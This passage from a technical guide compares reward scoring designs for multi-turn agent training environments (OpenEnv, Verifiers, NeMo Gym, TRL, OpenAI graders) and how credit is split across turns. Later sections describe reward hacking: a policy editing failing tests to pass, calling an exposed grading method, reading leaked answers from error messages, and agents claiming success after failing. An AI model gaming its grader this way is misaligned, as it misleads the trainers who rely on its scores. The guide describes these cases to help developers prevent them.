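A discount of 1 gives every step the full final score, and a discount of 0 gives it only to the last step. The default is 0.99, so the first of four steps gets 0.97 of the final score. A step's share depends only on its position, not on what the assistant did. If the exchange fails and the final score is 0, every step gets 0, including the correct lookups.

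The trainer has to request the discounted rewards separately. Each one already includes the discounted value of everything still to come, so adding them up counts the same success several times. The rewards for the four steps above add up to 3.44, but two unnecessary lookups at the start would raise the total to 4.69, so the slower exchange would score higher. The discounted rewards are only meaningful if the trainer keeps the steps separate.

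A TrajectoryRubric also depends on the environment to mark the end of the episode. If the environment never does, the scoring function never runs and the record keeps growing in memory. This could happen if the assistant stops before the exchange, or if the trainer enforces a turn limit that isn't built into the environment.

### A judge at every step

An LLMJudge is a rubric like any other, so a developer can easily put one in a plain rubric that runs at every step. If a trainer then collects eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, and each attempt takes 20 steps, one batch needs 10,240 calls to the judge, compared with 512 if only finished attempts are judged.

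OpenEnv recommends putting gates that need little compute before the judge, so that the judge never grades, say, a program that doesn't compile. This saves only the work that the rubric itself does. In the tutorial's coding environment, the tests run before the rubric starts, so skipping the test score saves almost no work.

A judge can also give the same work different scores. OpenEnv suggests saving scores for reuse and setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. This reduces the variation but may not eliminate it. If the attempts in a group are equally good, GRPO turns even slight noise in their scores into a full-sized update.

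Reading the judge's reply can introduce errors as well. The tutorial's example asks for a clarity rating from 0 to 10, then uses an option that clamps the rating to between 0 and 1, so a 2 and a 9 both become 1. A group of explanations that all got at least 1 out of 10 would receive identical scores, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Asking the judge for a number between 0 and 1 would fix this.

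The example also takes the first number in the reply as the rating. If the judge begins its reply with "On a scale of 0 to 10" despite its instructions, the score is 0. A reply without a number also defaults to 0, so a malfunctioning judge produces the same score as terrible work. Inside a Sequential rubric, that zero would override all the other scores.

### Verifiers scores finished episodes

Prime Intellect's Verifiers also keeps the rubric inside the environment, but doesn't run it at every step. Prime Intellect describes the rubric in *The Environment Model* as a set of scoring functions "evaluated after each rollout". In each round of training, the policy finishes its attempt, the rubric scores it, and then the software computes advantages. The timing is closer to that of a verification service that runs after the episode than to that of OpenEnv's plain rubrics.

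According to Prime Intellect's guide *Environments*, each scoring function can use the prompt, the policy's complete output, the reference answer and the environment's state. The rubric adds the functions' weighted scores, as WeightedSum does, but the weights need not sum to 1. A function with a weight of 0 appears in the logs without affecting the reward. A JudgeRubric adds a model judge.

The rubric runs after the attempts, so it can also compare several attempts at the same task. The guide's example adds 0.2 to the reward for any response that no other attempt in the group repeated. OpenEnv's forward method can't compare attempts by itself because it receives one action and one observation from a single episode. The example also gives the bonus to wrong answers, so if every attempt is wrong, GRPO reinforces the unique ones.

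Verifiers can also store a reward for each turn. Prime Intellect's *Reference* lists an optional reward field in each turn's record, and developers can fill it in by customizing the function that saves the turn. This happens outside the rubric, so an environment can produce a reward for each turn even though its rubric runs only once.

| | OpenEnv, plain rubric | OpenEnv, TrajectoryRubric | Verifiers rubric |
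|---|---|---|---|
| **When it scores** | At every step | When the episode is done | After the episode |
| **What it receives** | The latest action and observation | All actions and observations | The full attempt, the reference answer and the state |
| **Can compare attempts** | No | No | Yes |

This description applies to the original version of Verifiers, which Prime Intellect is phasing out. The company stopped maintaining the old code in July 2026, when it released a preview of a rewritten version, announced in *verifiers v1*. The new version separates the task from the program that runs the policy, so the same task can work with different coding agents. The scoring functions now belong to the task. In Prime Intellect's guide *Tasksets*, each function receives a record of the whole run. The guide's examples grade the policy's last reply, so they also score finished attempts. In the guide,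 "rubric" now means the written prompt with grading instructions for a model judge.

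## Verification after the episode ends

In NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, scoring is a separate request made after the policy has stopped acting. A model server runs the policy, and a resources server holds the tools, the task's state and the scoring code. An agent server passes messages between them and requests the score.

### From /seed_session to /verify

NVIDIA's *Resources Server APIs* sets out the sequence of requests. For the chair exchange, it would go like this:

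1. The agent server calls `/seed_session`. The resources server loads a fresh copy of the shop's database and stores it under a session ID.
2. The agent server sends the customer's request and the list of tools to the model server, and the policy writes a tool call.
3. The agent server forwards the call to an address on the resources server that matches the tool's name, such as `/get_order`. It sends the session ID too, so the tool works on the right copy of the database.
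4. The agent server adds the result to the policy's context, and the policy writes its next call. This repeats until the policy replies without calling a tool or reaches the step limit.
5. The agent server calls `/verify` with the full transcript and any grading data that came with the task, such as the expected database.
6. The resources server compares the final database with the expected one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

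(The standard agent server ends the episode at the first reply without a tool call, so a shop whose customer talks back needs a modified one.)

The attempts in a group usually run at the same time, so the session ID keeps a wrong replacement written by the assistant in one attempt from spoiling the database for the others.

This order of events avoids two problems that an ORS server has with the same task. `/verify` still runs if the assistant gives up without making another call, and the comparison includes any change the assistant makes after a correct exchange.

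### Databases, repositories and files

The comparison `/verify` should make depends on what the policy's work produces. In Workplace Assistant, an office environment with email, a calendar and other business tools, the result is a set of tables. A user might ask the policy to reply to Carlos's last email about a task update, and the task includes a list of reference tool calls that would do this correctly. According to NVIDIA's *Resources Server Implementation*, `/verify` takes the policy's calls from the transcript and runs them in a fresh copy of the environment. It runs the reference calls in another copy, then compares five tables between the two copies, including the emails and calendar events. The reward is 1 if all five match and 0 otherwise.

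The policy can therefore find Carlos's email by any search it likes. Comparing the calls would be simpler, but it would penalize every correct sequence of calls except the reference one. However, replaying the calls reproduces the policy's results only if the tools behave the same way each time. The text of the reply must also match the reference except for capitalization, which is presumably why the user dictates the exact wording.

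A software repair episode leaves behind a code repository. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real GitHub issues and grades each repair with tests that the policy doesn't see. Some of these tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, which shows that the bug is gone. Others already pass and must keep passing, which shows that the repair broke nothing they cover. Suppose a date library crashes on 29 February, two tests check that date, and 48 tests check the library's other functions. The repair counts as a success only if all 50 pass.

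The share of tests passed would be a poor reward here. A policy that changed nothing would score 48/50, or 0.96, while one that fixed the bug but broke three other tests would score 0.94.

In NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026), the policy works on software engineering tasks inside a container, an isolated system with the repository already set up. When the attempt ends, a second container runs the tests on the policy's patch, so packages or background processes left over from the attempt can't affect the result. Prime Intellect restores the original test files before grading, which undoes any edits the policy made to them.

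Terminal tasks can leave almost anything behind, so each one needs its own tests. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, give the example of a Java program that should count events by month but has two bugs. It crashes on the dates in its input, and once that is fixed, it numbers the months from 0, so January becomes month 00. Suppose a policy fixes only the crash. It would pass three of these five tests:

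| Test | Result | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| The report has five lines | Pass | 0.1 |
| No month has the number 00 | Fail | 0.3 |
| April 2011 has three events | Fail | 0.4 |
| The events add up to ten | Pass | 0.1 |
| Every line has the right format | Pass | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the half-repaired program scores 0.6 even though it puts every event in the wrong month. Unequal weights can correct for this. EnvCommons' *SETA*, the OpenReward version of the tasks, adds up the weights of the tests that pass, so the same program scores 0.3 with the example weights in the table.

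For their own training, Shen and colleagues rewarded each attempt with the unweighted share of tests it passed, plus 0.2 if it passed all of them. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% under pass-or-fail scoring to 86%. Partial credit is safer here than in SWE-bench because they reject any task in which a test passes before the policy has done anything. They also require a reference solution to pass every test, although this doesn't catch tests for requirements missing from the instructions.

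The size of the bonus can change which attempts the trainer reinforces. Suppose four attempts pass 0, 5, 8 and 10 of ten tests. With a bonus of 0.2, standard GRPO gives the attempt that passed eight an advantage of +0.40. In *SETA*, an earlier blog post about the project, Shen, Rainton and colleagues used a bonus of 1. That would lower the same attempt's advantage to −0.03, so the trainer would slightly discourage it.

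### What the final state leaves out

All of these checks assume that the final state shows whether the policy succeeded, which can be false even for a very simple task. In NVIDIA's *Stateful Environment*, a counter starts at 3, and the user asks the policy to add 2 and then report the value. `/verify` returns 1 if the stored counter is 5. A policy that adds 2 but tells the user the counter is 7 still receives a reward of 1. So does a policy that adds 2 and never reads the counter, because reading it doesn't change the stored value.

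The shop's lookups leave no trace either, so an assistant that picks a version of the chair at random and happens to be right gets the same reward of 1 as one that looks up the versions to find the cheapest. Such luck partly averages out over many attempts. If the chair comes in five versions, a guess succeeds one time in five, so GRPO favours comparing the prices. But averaging doesn't correct for a shortcut that always works, such as exchanging the chair without asking the customer to confirm.

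The comparison also can't detect harm from a change that the assistant later reverses. Suppose it changes the wrong customer's address, notices the mistake and changes it back. It gets the same score as an assistant that never made the mistake, although in a real shop a parcel could have gone to the wrong address in the meantime. NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* lists recovery from mistakes as an advantage of comparing final states, and it is reasonable to reward an assistant for correcting itself.

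Successes with hidden problems seem to be common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found in *Beyond Task Completion* that 27–78% of language models' reported successes on τ-bench, the benchmark that includes the shop, concealed violations of procedure. These figures depend on what counts as a violation, but even at the low end, training on the benchmark's score would reinforce bad behaviour in more than a quarter of successful episodes.

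Since `/verify` also receives the transcript, a developer can check for some of these problems. For example, the shop's scorer could return 0 if the exchange happened before the customer agreed to it, or if the assistant wrote to another customer's record. Each rule needs a precise test. In one of NVIDIA's examples, `/verify` reads only the transcript and returns 1 if the policy called a tool for squaring numbers, regardless of which number it squared.

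Final checks work best when no single tool call determines whether the task succeeded. Suppose the customer wants to exchange the chair, return a lamp and receive both refunds on the same gift card. Each call could be valid on its own while the combined result is still wrong.

Another strength is that a database comparison doesn't rely on the policy's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that announce success after failing. It uses data from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because the benchmark's completion labels come from the database rather than from what the agent said.

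### Several scores, or a model judge

A verifier can return several scores at once. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* uses as its example a weather assistant that should make one tool call for the right city and write nothing else. The assistant gets one point each for the correct call, valid arguments and format. `/verify` returns all three scores and their sum.

GRPO uses only the sum of the reward components, so an assistant that looks up the right city but adds an unwanted sentence gets the same 2 points as one that looks up the wrong city and adds nothing. NVIDIA recommends returning the components for trainers that can handle each one separately.

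`/verify` can also call a model judge. In NVIDIA's *LLM as Judge*, the policy receives harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. A second model classifies the answer as helping or refusing. The reward is 1 for helping, 0 for refusing and 0.5 if the judge's reply contains neither of the expected labels. NVIDIA recommends a deterministic program when one can do the check, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable.

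Even checking the final state doesn't require a real database. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* proposes a simulation in which a language model reads the whole interaction and infers what the final state would be. Model judges then decide whether the agent reached the goal. This removes the need to build a working shop, but a mistake in the inferred state can cause a wrong score.

### Scoring every step in NeMo Gym

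Kolavi and colleagues classify NeMo Gym as post-episode verification. That classification fits its `/seed_session` and `/verify` interface, but NeMo Gym also offers GymnasiumServer, which scores every step and has no `/verify`. After `/reset` starts the episode, the agent server sends each of the policy's outputs to `/step`, which carries out any tool calls and returns the results with a reward. The agent server adds up the rewards and returns the total with the transcript.

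`/step` receives everything the policy wrote, including messages to the customer, and can keep a record of the session. In the shop, it could penalize an exchange made without the customer's agreement as soon as it happened. But repeated lookups could inflate the total reward, as with summed ORS rewards.

`/verify` may also return a reward some time after the environment computed it. NeMo Gym can run OpenEnv environments, which may score each step during the episode. In that case, `/verify` only returns the accumulated reward at the end.

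### Slow tests and time-outs

When the only score comes at the end, the trainer can't use an attempt until the policy has finished and the tests have run. In its case study on software repair, NVIDIA ran 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 512 at once, and estimated that each attempt needed about one CPU core. An attempt could alternate between model calls and commands up to 100 times. The fastest training step took around 20 minutes, compared with about seven in NVIDIA's other environments. A step includes generating the attempts and updating the model, so the tests account for only part of the difference.

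NVIDIA moved the software tasks for its Nemotron 3 Super model into a separate training stage so that they wouldn't hold up the faster tasks. *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* gives each attempt up to 200 turns, with a one-hour time-out. Even the longest attempts receive only a single pass-or-fail reward at the end.

The containers can also slow down training. Shen and colleagues found that running 256 or more of them on the training machine overloaded its processors and disks, so they moved the containers to remote servers.

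Developers also have to decide what a time-out should score. A 0 is fair if the policy spent the hour repeating a command that didn't work, but if a server stalled, a 0 discourages behaviour that may have been good. Server failures are a particular problem for a final check because the state has to survive until the end. If a server crashes and loses the shop's database after the exchange, `/verify` has nothing to compare. NVIDIA tells developers to mark such an episode so that the trainer leaves it out.

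The same applies when a call to a judge fails. The code in NVIDIA's example about harmless questions gives 0.5 both when the judge's reply is unclear and when the call fails. Suppose four answers are all helpful, but the judge call for the last one times out. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of −1.73, as if it were the only failure in the group. NVIDIA recommends that new environments record a failed call as an error, with no score, to distinguish it from an unclear reply.

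## Scoring functions outside the environment, and who owns the scoring code

In ORS, OpenEnv and NeMo Gym, the person who builds the environment also decides how episodes are scored. When scoring is external, whoever runs the training decides this instead. The environment runs the tools and keeps the state, and a function in the training script scores each finished episode.

### One counter, two rewards

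TRL, Hugging Face's trainer, accepts these functions through an argument called `reward_funcs`. Hugging Face demonstrates it with an environment that contains only a counter. The counter starts at 0, the policy has one tool, which adds a number to it, and the prompts ask for increases of 1 to 6. When the episodes are over, the trainer calls the reward function with

- the prompts and the policy's output;
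- the environment objects, one per episode, as the episodes left them;
- the other columns of the dataset, such as a reference answer;
- the trainer's own state, such as the current training step.

The function returns a list with one number per episode.

In the demonstration, the reward is the counter's final value. Hugging Face labels this a dummy reward, and nobody should train on it, because a policy asked to add 3 would score higher by adding 3,000. A developer could fix this without changing the environment's code by adding a dataset column with the target value and having the scoring function return 1 if the counter matches it and 0 otherwise.

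The main attraction of this design is that different teams can write their own scoring functions for the same environment. For the chair exchange, a dataset column could hold the correct final database, and the function could compare it with the database the assistant left. Another team could use the same shop to train an assistant to make fewer lookups. Their function would subtract a little from the reward for each one, and they wouldn't need to ask the shop's author for anything.

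The scoring function takes the trainer's state as one of its inputs so that the reward can change during training, for example from partial credit to pass or fail. Such a change makes the reward curve harder to read, because a score of 0.6 early in training doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 later.

A scoring function in the training script doesn't always contain the scoring rule. With ORS and OpenEnv, it usually just returns the score the environment computed, and in Hugging Face's simplest OpenEnv example it is a single line. To find out who scores the policy, one has to look for the code that computes the score.

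### Uploading a grader

Some companies run the training themselves and let the customer supply the data and the scorer. In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, described in *Graders*, the customer can choose a ready-made check, write a prompt for a model judge or upload a Python function called `grade(sample, item)`. `sample` holds the model's output, including its text and tool calls, and `item` holds the dataset row, including any reference answer. The function returns a single number.

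OpenAI runs the uploaded grader for at most two minutes, with up to 2 GB of memory and no network access, so it can't query the shop's database as a function in a TRL script can. It has to judge the exchange from the tool calls, for instance by checking that the exchange call names the right chair. This is weaker than comparing databases, because a correct call may still have failed.

The score depends on very little that could change unexpectedly, because the scoring function runs in a dated software image with fixed versions of 16 packages. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service, where each job takes one grader, which may combine several others.

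### Are SkyRL Gym and GEM external?

Kolavi and colleagues give SkyRL Gym and GEM as their two examples of external scoring. The documentation of both makes this debatable.

Axon-RL's *Advanced*, part of GEM's documentation, describes an environment that contains both the answer key and the scorer. The policy must reverse a string of five random characters. The environment's `reset()` method generates and stores the string. Its `step()` method extracts the policy's answer, reverses it, compares it with the stored string and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

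SkyRL Gym works the same way. *Training a Multi-Turn Search Agent with SkyRL* (Tang, Liu and Griggs, 2025) defines a search environment whose `step()` method returns observations, rewards and a flag for the end of the episode. lynnliu030 (2025), in *[Gym] Add AIME*, contributed a mathematics environment to SkyRL Gym. Its `step()` method computes the reward from a correct answer that the environment stores.

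A trainer can simply collect the rewards that the environment returns. The example code in *GYM Environment Training*, from the manual for the Swift training framework, calls `step()` after each turn and adds the reward to a running total.

Kolavi and colleagues explain their choice by pointing out that neither framework provides scoring components like OpenEnv's gates and weighted sums, so developers write the reward function themselves. Both frameworks also run inside the trainer's process, not on a separate server, so the same person may well own the environment and the training script. But the same guide describes the reward in these frameworks as whatever `step()` returns, which is hard to reconcile with a training script that decides the score.

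The classification matters most when someone wants to switch trainers. In *General Experience Maker*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) separated GEM's environments from the training framework so that they would work with several trainers. Moving the string environment to another trainer also moves its scorer, while a TRL reward function remains in the old script. SkyRL Gym and GEM are probably better described as keeping the scorer in the environment without supplying a rubric object to build it from. TRL's `reward_funcs` is a clearer example of external scoring, at least when the function computes the score itself.

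### When no score arrives

A reward function can crash, time out or have nothing to grade. TRL lets it return None, Python's value for "nothing", instead of a score of 0, which would count as an ordinary low score. According to Hugging Face, if every reward function returns None for an episode, GRPO leaves that episode out of the group's baseline and gives it an advantage of zero.

Suppose the assistant attempts the chair exchange four times. It succeeds in episodes 1 and 4, but the grader crashes on episode 4. The table shows the advantages if the developer records the crash as 0, if the developer records it as None, and if the grader had worked:

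| Episode | Crash recorded as 0 | Crash recorded as None | Grader works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct exchange | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1 |
| 2. Wrong replacement | −0.58 | −0.71 | −1 |
| 3. Never called the exchange tool | −0.58 | −0.71 | −1 |
| 4. Correct exchange, grader crashes | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |

If a grader crash is scored as 0, the trainer discourages a correct exchange as much as a wrong one. If crashes are random, this only adds noise. If the grader always times out on long conversations, the policy learns to avoid them, including those with customers who need more help.

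With None, episode 4 contributes no reward signal, and the other three episodes still push the model in the right direction. Episode 4's tokens still count when the trainer averages the update, so if these four episodes make up the whole batch and are equally long, the update from the other three is a quarter smaller than it would be without episode 4. Any penalty for drifting from a reference model also still applies.

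None is the wrong choice when the policy itself is the reason that there is nothing to grade. Suppose an ORS server scores only the exchange call, and two of four assistants give up before making it. TRL's default function returns None for both:

| Episode | Giving up recorded as None | Giving up recorded as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exchange | +1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong replacement | −1 | −0.58 |
| Gave up | 0 | −0.58 |
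| Gave up | 0 | −0.58 |

If an episode is left unscored (`None`) when the policy gives up, giving up is safer than trying and getting it wrong, so a policy that usually fails may learn to stop early. Hugging Face therefore advises developers to return an explicit failure score if the policy gives up or reaches its limit on tool calls, and to leave an episode unscored when the infrastructure or the grader fails.

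OpenAI's service instead records a grade of 0 if the Python function crashes or returns something other than a valid number, or if a model judge's reply isn't numeric. If the trainer treats that 0 like any other, a bug in the customer's grader can make good answers count as failures.

This rule has some merit because, if a crash produced no score, a policy could escape the penalty for a bad answer by writing something the grader can't process. With a score of 0, crashing the grader is never better than failing. The best solution is to find out what caused the error. OpenAI's interface for testing graders, documented in *Alpha*, already distinguishes some causes by reporting separately whether a model judge refused to answer, gave a reply that the software couldn't parse or suffered a server error.

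TRL's ready-made check for mathematical answers follows the same logic. According to the copy of its documentation on Mintlify, the function returns 0 for a wrong answer but None if it can't parse the reference solution, a failure the policy didn't cause.

### Four ways to lose a missing score

Returning None from the right place isn't always enough, because other parts of the training code can turn it back into a number or hide it.

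When there is more than one reward function, TRL adds up their scores and skips any None. Suppose a second function gives each of the four exchanges 1 point for correct formatting. The correctness scores are 1, 0, 0 and None, so the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The exchange whose check crashed gets the same total as the two that failed, and the advantages are the same as if the developer had recorded a 0 for it. To prevent this, one function can compute both scores and return None if either check breaks.

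In Hugging Face's OpenEnv examples, the environment object sets its reward to 0 at the start of the episode, and the reward function reads that value at the end. An assistant that gives up gets a 0, as it should, but so does one whose server fails before returning any reward. TRL's ORS adapter also starts its `reward` value at 0, for compatibility, but its default reward function checks the list of observed rewards instead. A developer whose custom function reads only `reward` won't be able to distinguish the two cases.

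Reward functions in TRL can return None for tasks they aren't meant to score, so one training run can mix several kinds of task. Hugging Face's manual demonstrates this with a mathematics function and a programming function, but the dataset labels the programming problems "code" while the programming function checks for "coding". Both functions therefore return None for every programming problem, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

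The average reward alone can be misleading when the grader crashes. Suppose 40 of 100 episodes succeed, for an average reward of 0.40. If the grader then crashes on 30 of the 60 failures, the average over the scored episodes rises to 40/70, or 0.57, although the policy is no better. Hugging Face recommends tracking the share of episodes that receive a score alongside the average reward.

### Who controls what

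The four designs differ in who controls the scorer as well as in when it runs:

| | Score with each tool call (ORS) | Rubric object (OpenEnv) | Check after the episode (NeMo Gym) | Function in the training script (TRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the scorer** | The environment's developer | The environment's developer | The environment's developer | Whoever runs the training |
| **Where it runs** | On the environment's server, inside the tools | On the environment's server, separate from the tools | On the server that also runs the tools | In the training program |
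| **Who holds the answer key** | The environment's server | Usually the environment's server | The task data, which the agent server sends to the scorer | The training dataset |
| **Who can change the scorer** | Whoever runs the server | Whoever runs the server | Whoever runs the server | Whoever edits the training script |
| **Whether the policy's tools can reach it** | Calling a tool runs its scorer | The rubric isn't a tool | The scorer isn't a tool, but shares a server with the tools | Not if the scorer stays out of the environment class |

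These arrangements are usual, but one person can fill all the roles, and a server can run on the same machine as the trainer. Prime Intellect's Verifiers also uses a rubric design. Unlike OpenEnv, it packages the dataset, answers and reward functions together, and the package runs inside the training program.

The answer key should be listed separately from the scoring code because editing it changes the score without changing the code. In some designs, the data contains most of the scoring rule. Thinking Machines' *Rubric-based Grading for LLMs* gives a recipe in which each dataset row contains questions for a model judge, instructions for formatting the score, and a pattern for extracting it. For the task "What is 122 + 12?", the question is whether the chatbot correctly gets 134. If someone typed 143 by mistake, the code would still be correct, but a judge that followed the question would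 reward the wrong sum.

### Moving a scorer to another trainer

A scorer on a server is easy to reuse because any trainer that can send it the right messages gets the same rewards. Trainers still have to combine those rewards in the same way.

A TRL reward function is less portable because it depends on TRL's argument names and data formats. A developer can reduce this problem by putting the comparison in an ordinary function, such as one that takes two databases and returns a score, and using the reward function only to fetch the databases.

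A scorer that runs in the training program must also work with that program's software packages. Kolavi and colleagues warn that one conflicting version of a package such as NumPy can break training, and that a crash in the environment's code can take down a training process. Running the scorer in its own container avoids both problems but adds another service to run and monitor.

### Using one scorer for training and evaluation

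An uploaded Python grader is easy to move because it needs only two dictionaries, one with the model's output and one with the dataset row. This matters to OpenAI's customers because the company's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform, including its graders. Existing fine-tuning customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

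Customers who used the same grader on both services therefore lose the evaluations service more than five weeks before the training service. Those who wrote their grader in Python can run it on their own computers, but those who used a ready-made text comparison or a model judge have to rebuild it. The rebuilt grader may give slightly different scores, which would make old and new results hard to compare.

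Anyone who shares a scorer in this way still needs a second measure, as with OpenEnv's rubrics. OpenAI suggests using human expert evaluations to detect a policy that exploits a model judge. When Thinking Machines trained a model on simple addition, where a right answer is easy to recognise, the average test reward rose from 0.354 to 0.994 within 60 steps. The reward also climbed steadily in its recipe for a dataset of general chat responses, but Thinking Machines cautions that this doesn't guarantee a better model.

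### Changes that nobody announces

When somebody else runs the scoring server, they can change the reward during a training run. Suppose they raise the reward for looking up a price list from 0.1 to 0.3. The training script stays the same, but the policy now trains on a different objective. The average reward may jump, which is easy to mistake for progress.

Hugging Face recommends that developers copy an OpenEnv environment to their own account before training, because a shared server may not handle enough simultaneous connections. A copy also prevents the original owner from changing the scorer the developer uses, which seems at least as good a reason to make one. Downloading the environment gives the same protection only if the developer fixes the version. Hugging Face's example command for running a container specifies the "latest" image, so a developer who repeats a run months later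 could get a different scorer.

A scoring function in the training script changes only when someone edits it, and the edit appears in the project's history if the team keeps one. But the services that the function calls can change without such an edit. If a TRL function sends answers to a model judge, for example, whoever runs the judge can change how the answers are scored. OpenAI's graders reduce this risk by naming dated versions of the judging model.

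### Finding faults before training

A reward function in a public training script is easy to inspect. When a remote server computes the reward, even with an OpenEnv rubric, the trainer may receive only a number, unless the metadata includes an explanation or the server's code is public.

Code review can catch errors that would stop a run. In August 2025, lynnliu030 proposed adding problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination to SkyRL Gym. The scoring helper was supposed to return a number, but it returned a dictionary with the score, a correctness flag and the extracted answer, and `step()` passed the whole dictionary on as the reward. Gemini Code Assist, Google's automated code reviewer, flagged this as a critical error that would make the code fail when it ran.

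A scorer that rejects correct answers without crashing is harder to notice than one that crashes. To help catch such errors, one of SkyRL's human reviewers asked for a test that runs an existing model on the problems before training and compares its accuracy with published results. If a model that normally solves 70% of the problems solves only 20%, the scorer or the prompt is probably at fault. The reviewer also asked for a warning in the documentation that the parser treats a less-than sign as the start of the marker that ends a response. This could plausibly cause errors, since less-than signs are common in mathematics.

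For environments without published results, Hugging Face similarly recommends running a few episodes by hand and checking that a capable model scores higher than random behaviour. This would catch a scorer that always gives the same score. It wouldn't catch the counter's dummy reward, because a capable model that adds 3 when asked to add 3 may well score higher than random tool calls. The problem appears only once training pushes the numbers up.

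TRL can also record extra columns for each episode. Hugging Face's example logs the correct answer beside the answer the scorer extracted from the policy's output. A person who reads a few dozen rows can see whether the policy got the problem wrong or the scorer misread its answer.

### Keeping the scorer away from the policy

A policy can exploit a scorer without changing it, as the slide-making model did when it called the review tool 35 times. If the policy can also write files or run commands, it may be able to alter the scorer or the evidence it reads. Suppose the tests for a software repair are in the same folder as the code. A policy that edits a failing test so that it passes gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug, and the trainer reinforces both. The policy can learn to do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces the edit once a single attempt happens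 to make it and scores higher than the others in its group.

Even when the scoring function is in the training script, the policy can change the test results if the function runs the tests in the policy's own container. The tests also have to be out of the policy's reach, which is why NVIDIA runs them in a second container and Prime Intellect restores the original files before grading.

TRL adds some risks of its own because its trainer offers the policy every public method of the environment class, except `reset()`, as a tool. If a developer writes the shop's final check as a documented method called `check_exchange`, the policy can call it during the episode. OpenEnv prevents this by keeping rubrics internal. In TRL, naming the method `_check_exchange` keeps it off the tool list, because Python treats names that begin with an underscore as private.

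Reference answers can also leak to the policy. TRL passes every column of the dataset to `reset()`, including the reference answers, and adds any text that `reset()` returns to the policy's prompt. It also shows the policy the message from any error a tool raises. An error such as "expected item 4417, received item 2093" helps a developer debug the shop, but it also gives the policy the correct chair's item number.

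An uploaded OpenAI grader runs separately from the model and receives the model's output only as data. That separation is lost if the grader executes a program that the model wrote, because the program runs alongside the grading code and may be able to interfere with it. A safer grader would run the program in a separate process with no access to the expected answers, then compare the program's results with those answers.

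## How a score is divided among the steps of an episode

An environment can score every turn, but what the policy learns from those scores depends on how the trainer converts them into advantages. Suppose the assistant exchanges the chair correctly in one attempt, and its four turns score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The other three attempts in the group fail and score 0 on every turn. To keep the arithmetic simple, each attempt takes four turns, and those that never call the exchange tool end with a message to the customer.

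### Three rules, one episode

Standard GRPO adds up the rewards of each attempt and gives every turn the same advantage, here +1.73.

A second rule uses the reward-to-go, which counts only the rewards from a turn onwards, since a turn can't affect what came before it. For turn $k$ of episode $i$,

$$G_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K} \gamma^{\,l-k}\, r_{i,l}$$

where $r_{i,l}$ is the reward for turn $l$, $K$ is the number of turns, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, the four turns get 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same numbers that OpenEnv's TrajectoryRubric produces. The trainer still has to compare them with something, such as the group's average at the same turn.

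The third rule, multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO), comes from Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. It normalizes the scores at each turn separately. In the simpler form that Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, give, the advantage is

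$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_{i}$$

Here $A^{I}_{i,l}$ is the intermediate advantage: the reward for turn $l$, minus the group's mean reward at that turn, divided by the group's standard deviation at that turn. $A^{O}_{i}$ is the outcome advantage, computed in the same way from the final score. Each turn therefore gets credit for itself, for the intermediate turns after it and for the outcome. (Wei and colleagues also discount the later terms.)

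| Turn | Reward | One advantage for all turns | Reward-to-go minus group mean | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 0 | +1.73 | +0.55 | +1.73 |
| Retrieve the order | 0 | +1.73 | +0.61 | +1.73 |
| Look up versions of the chair | 0 | +1.73 | +0.68 | +1.73 |
| Exchange the chair | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

MT-GRPO gives the same result as standard GRPO because every intermediate reward is zero, leaving only the final reward to compare. The reward-to-go favours later turns only because of the discount. If the trainer also divided by the standard deviation at each turn, the discount would cancel and every turn would get +1.73 again.

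The rules diverge once the lookups earn 0.1 each. The second attempt found all the right records and then ordered the wrong replacement:

| Turn | Reward | One advantage for all turns | Reward-to-go minus group mean | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 0.1 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +1.15 |
| Retrieve the order | 0.1 | −0.36 | −0.16 | +0.58 |
| Look up versions of the chair | 0.1 | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0 |
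| Exchange for the wrong chair | 0 | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The environment returned the same four numbers in each case, but only MT-GRPO reinforces the account lookup. Reward-to-go discourages it because the successful attempt made the same lookup and went on to earn 1.

MT-GRPO's advantages also don't depend on the size of the reward for a lookup. At each of the first three turns, three attempts earn 0.1 and one earns 0, which gives +0.58 and −1.73 after normalization. A reward of 0.01 or 10 would give the same advantages. Choosing a small reward such as 0.1 therefore doesn't keep the lookups less important than the exchange. The first turn of the attempt with the wrong customer gets an advantage of −5.77, ten times its outcome advantage.

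### Which turns to compare

In Wei and colleagues' version, the policy tries several actions from the same state at each turn, so the comparison is fair. With $G$ actions per turn and $K$ turns, this requires $G^{K-1}$ attempts. Four actions at each step of the chair exchange would take 64 attempts, and eight actions over ten turns would take about 134 million. They tested the method on a two-turn search task, where it needs no more attempts than standard GRPO. The method also requires every attempt in a group to have the same number of turns.

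Modecrua and colleagues instead compare turns at the same position in different attempts. This requires no extra work, but the turns may have little in common. If one assistant asks for the customer's email address before looking up the account, its first turn earns 0 and gets the same intermediate advantage, −1, as the turn in which another assistant looked up the wrong customer.

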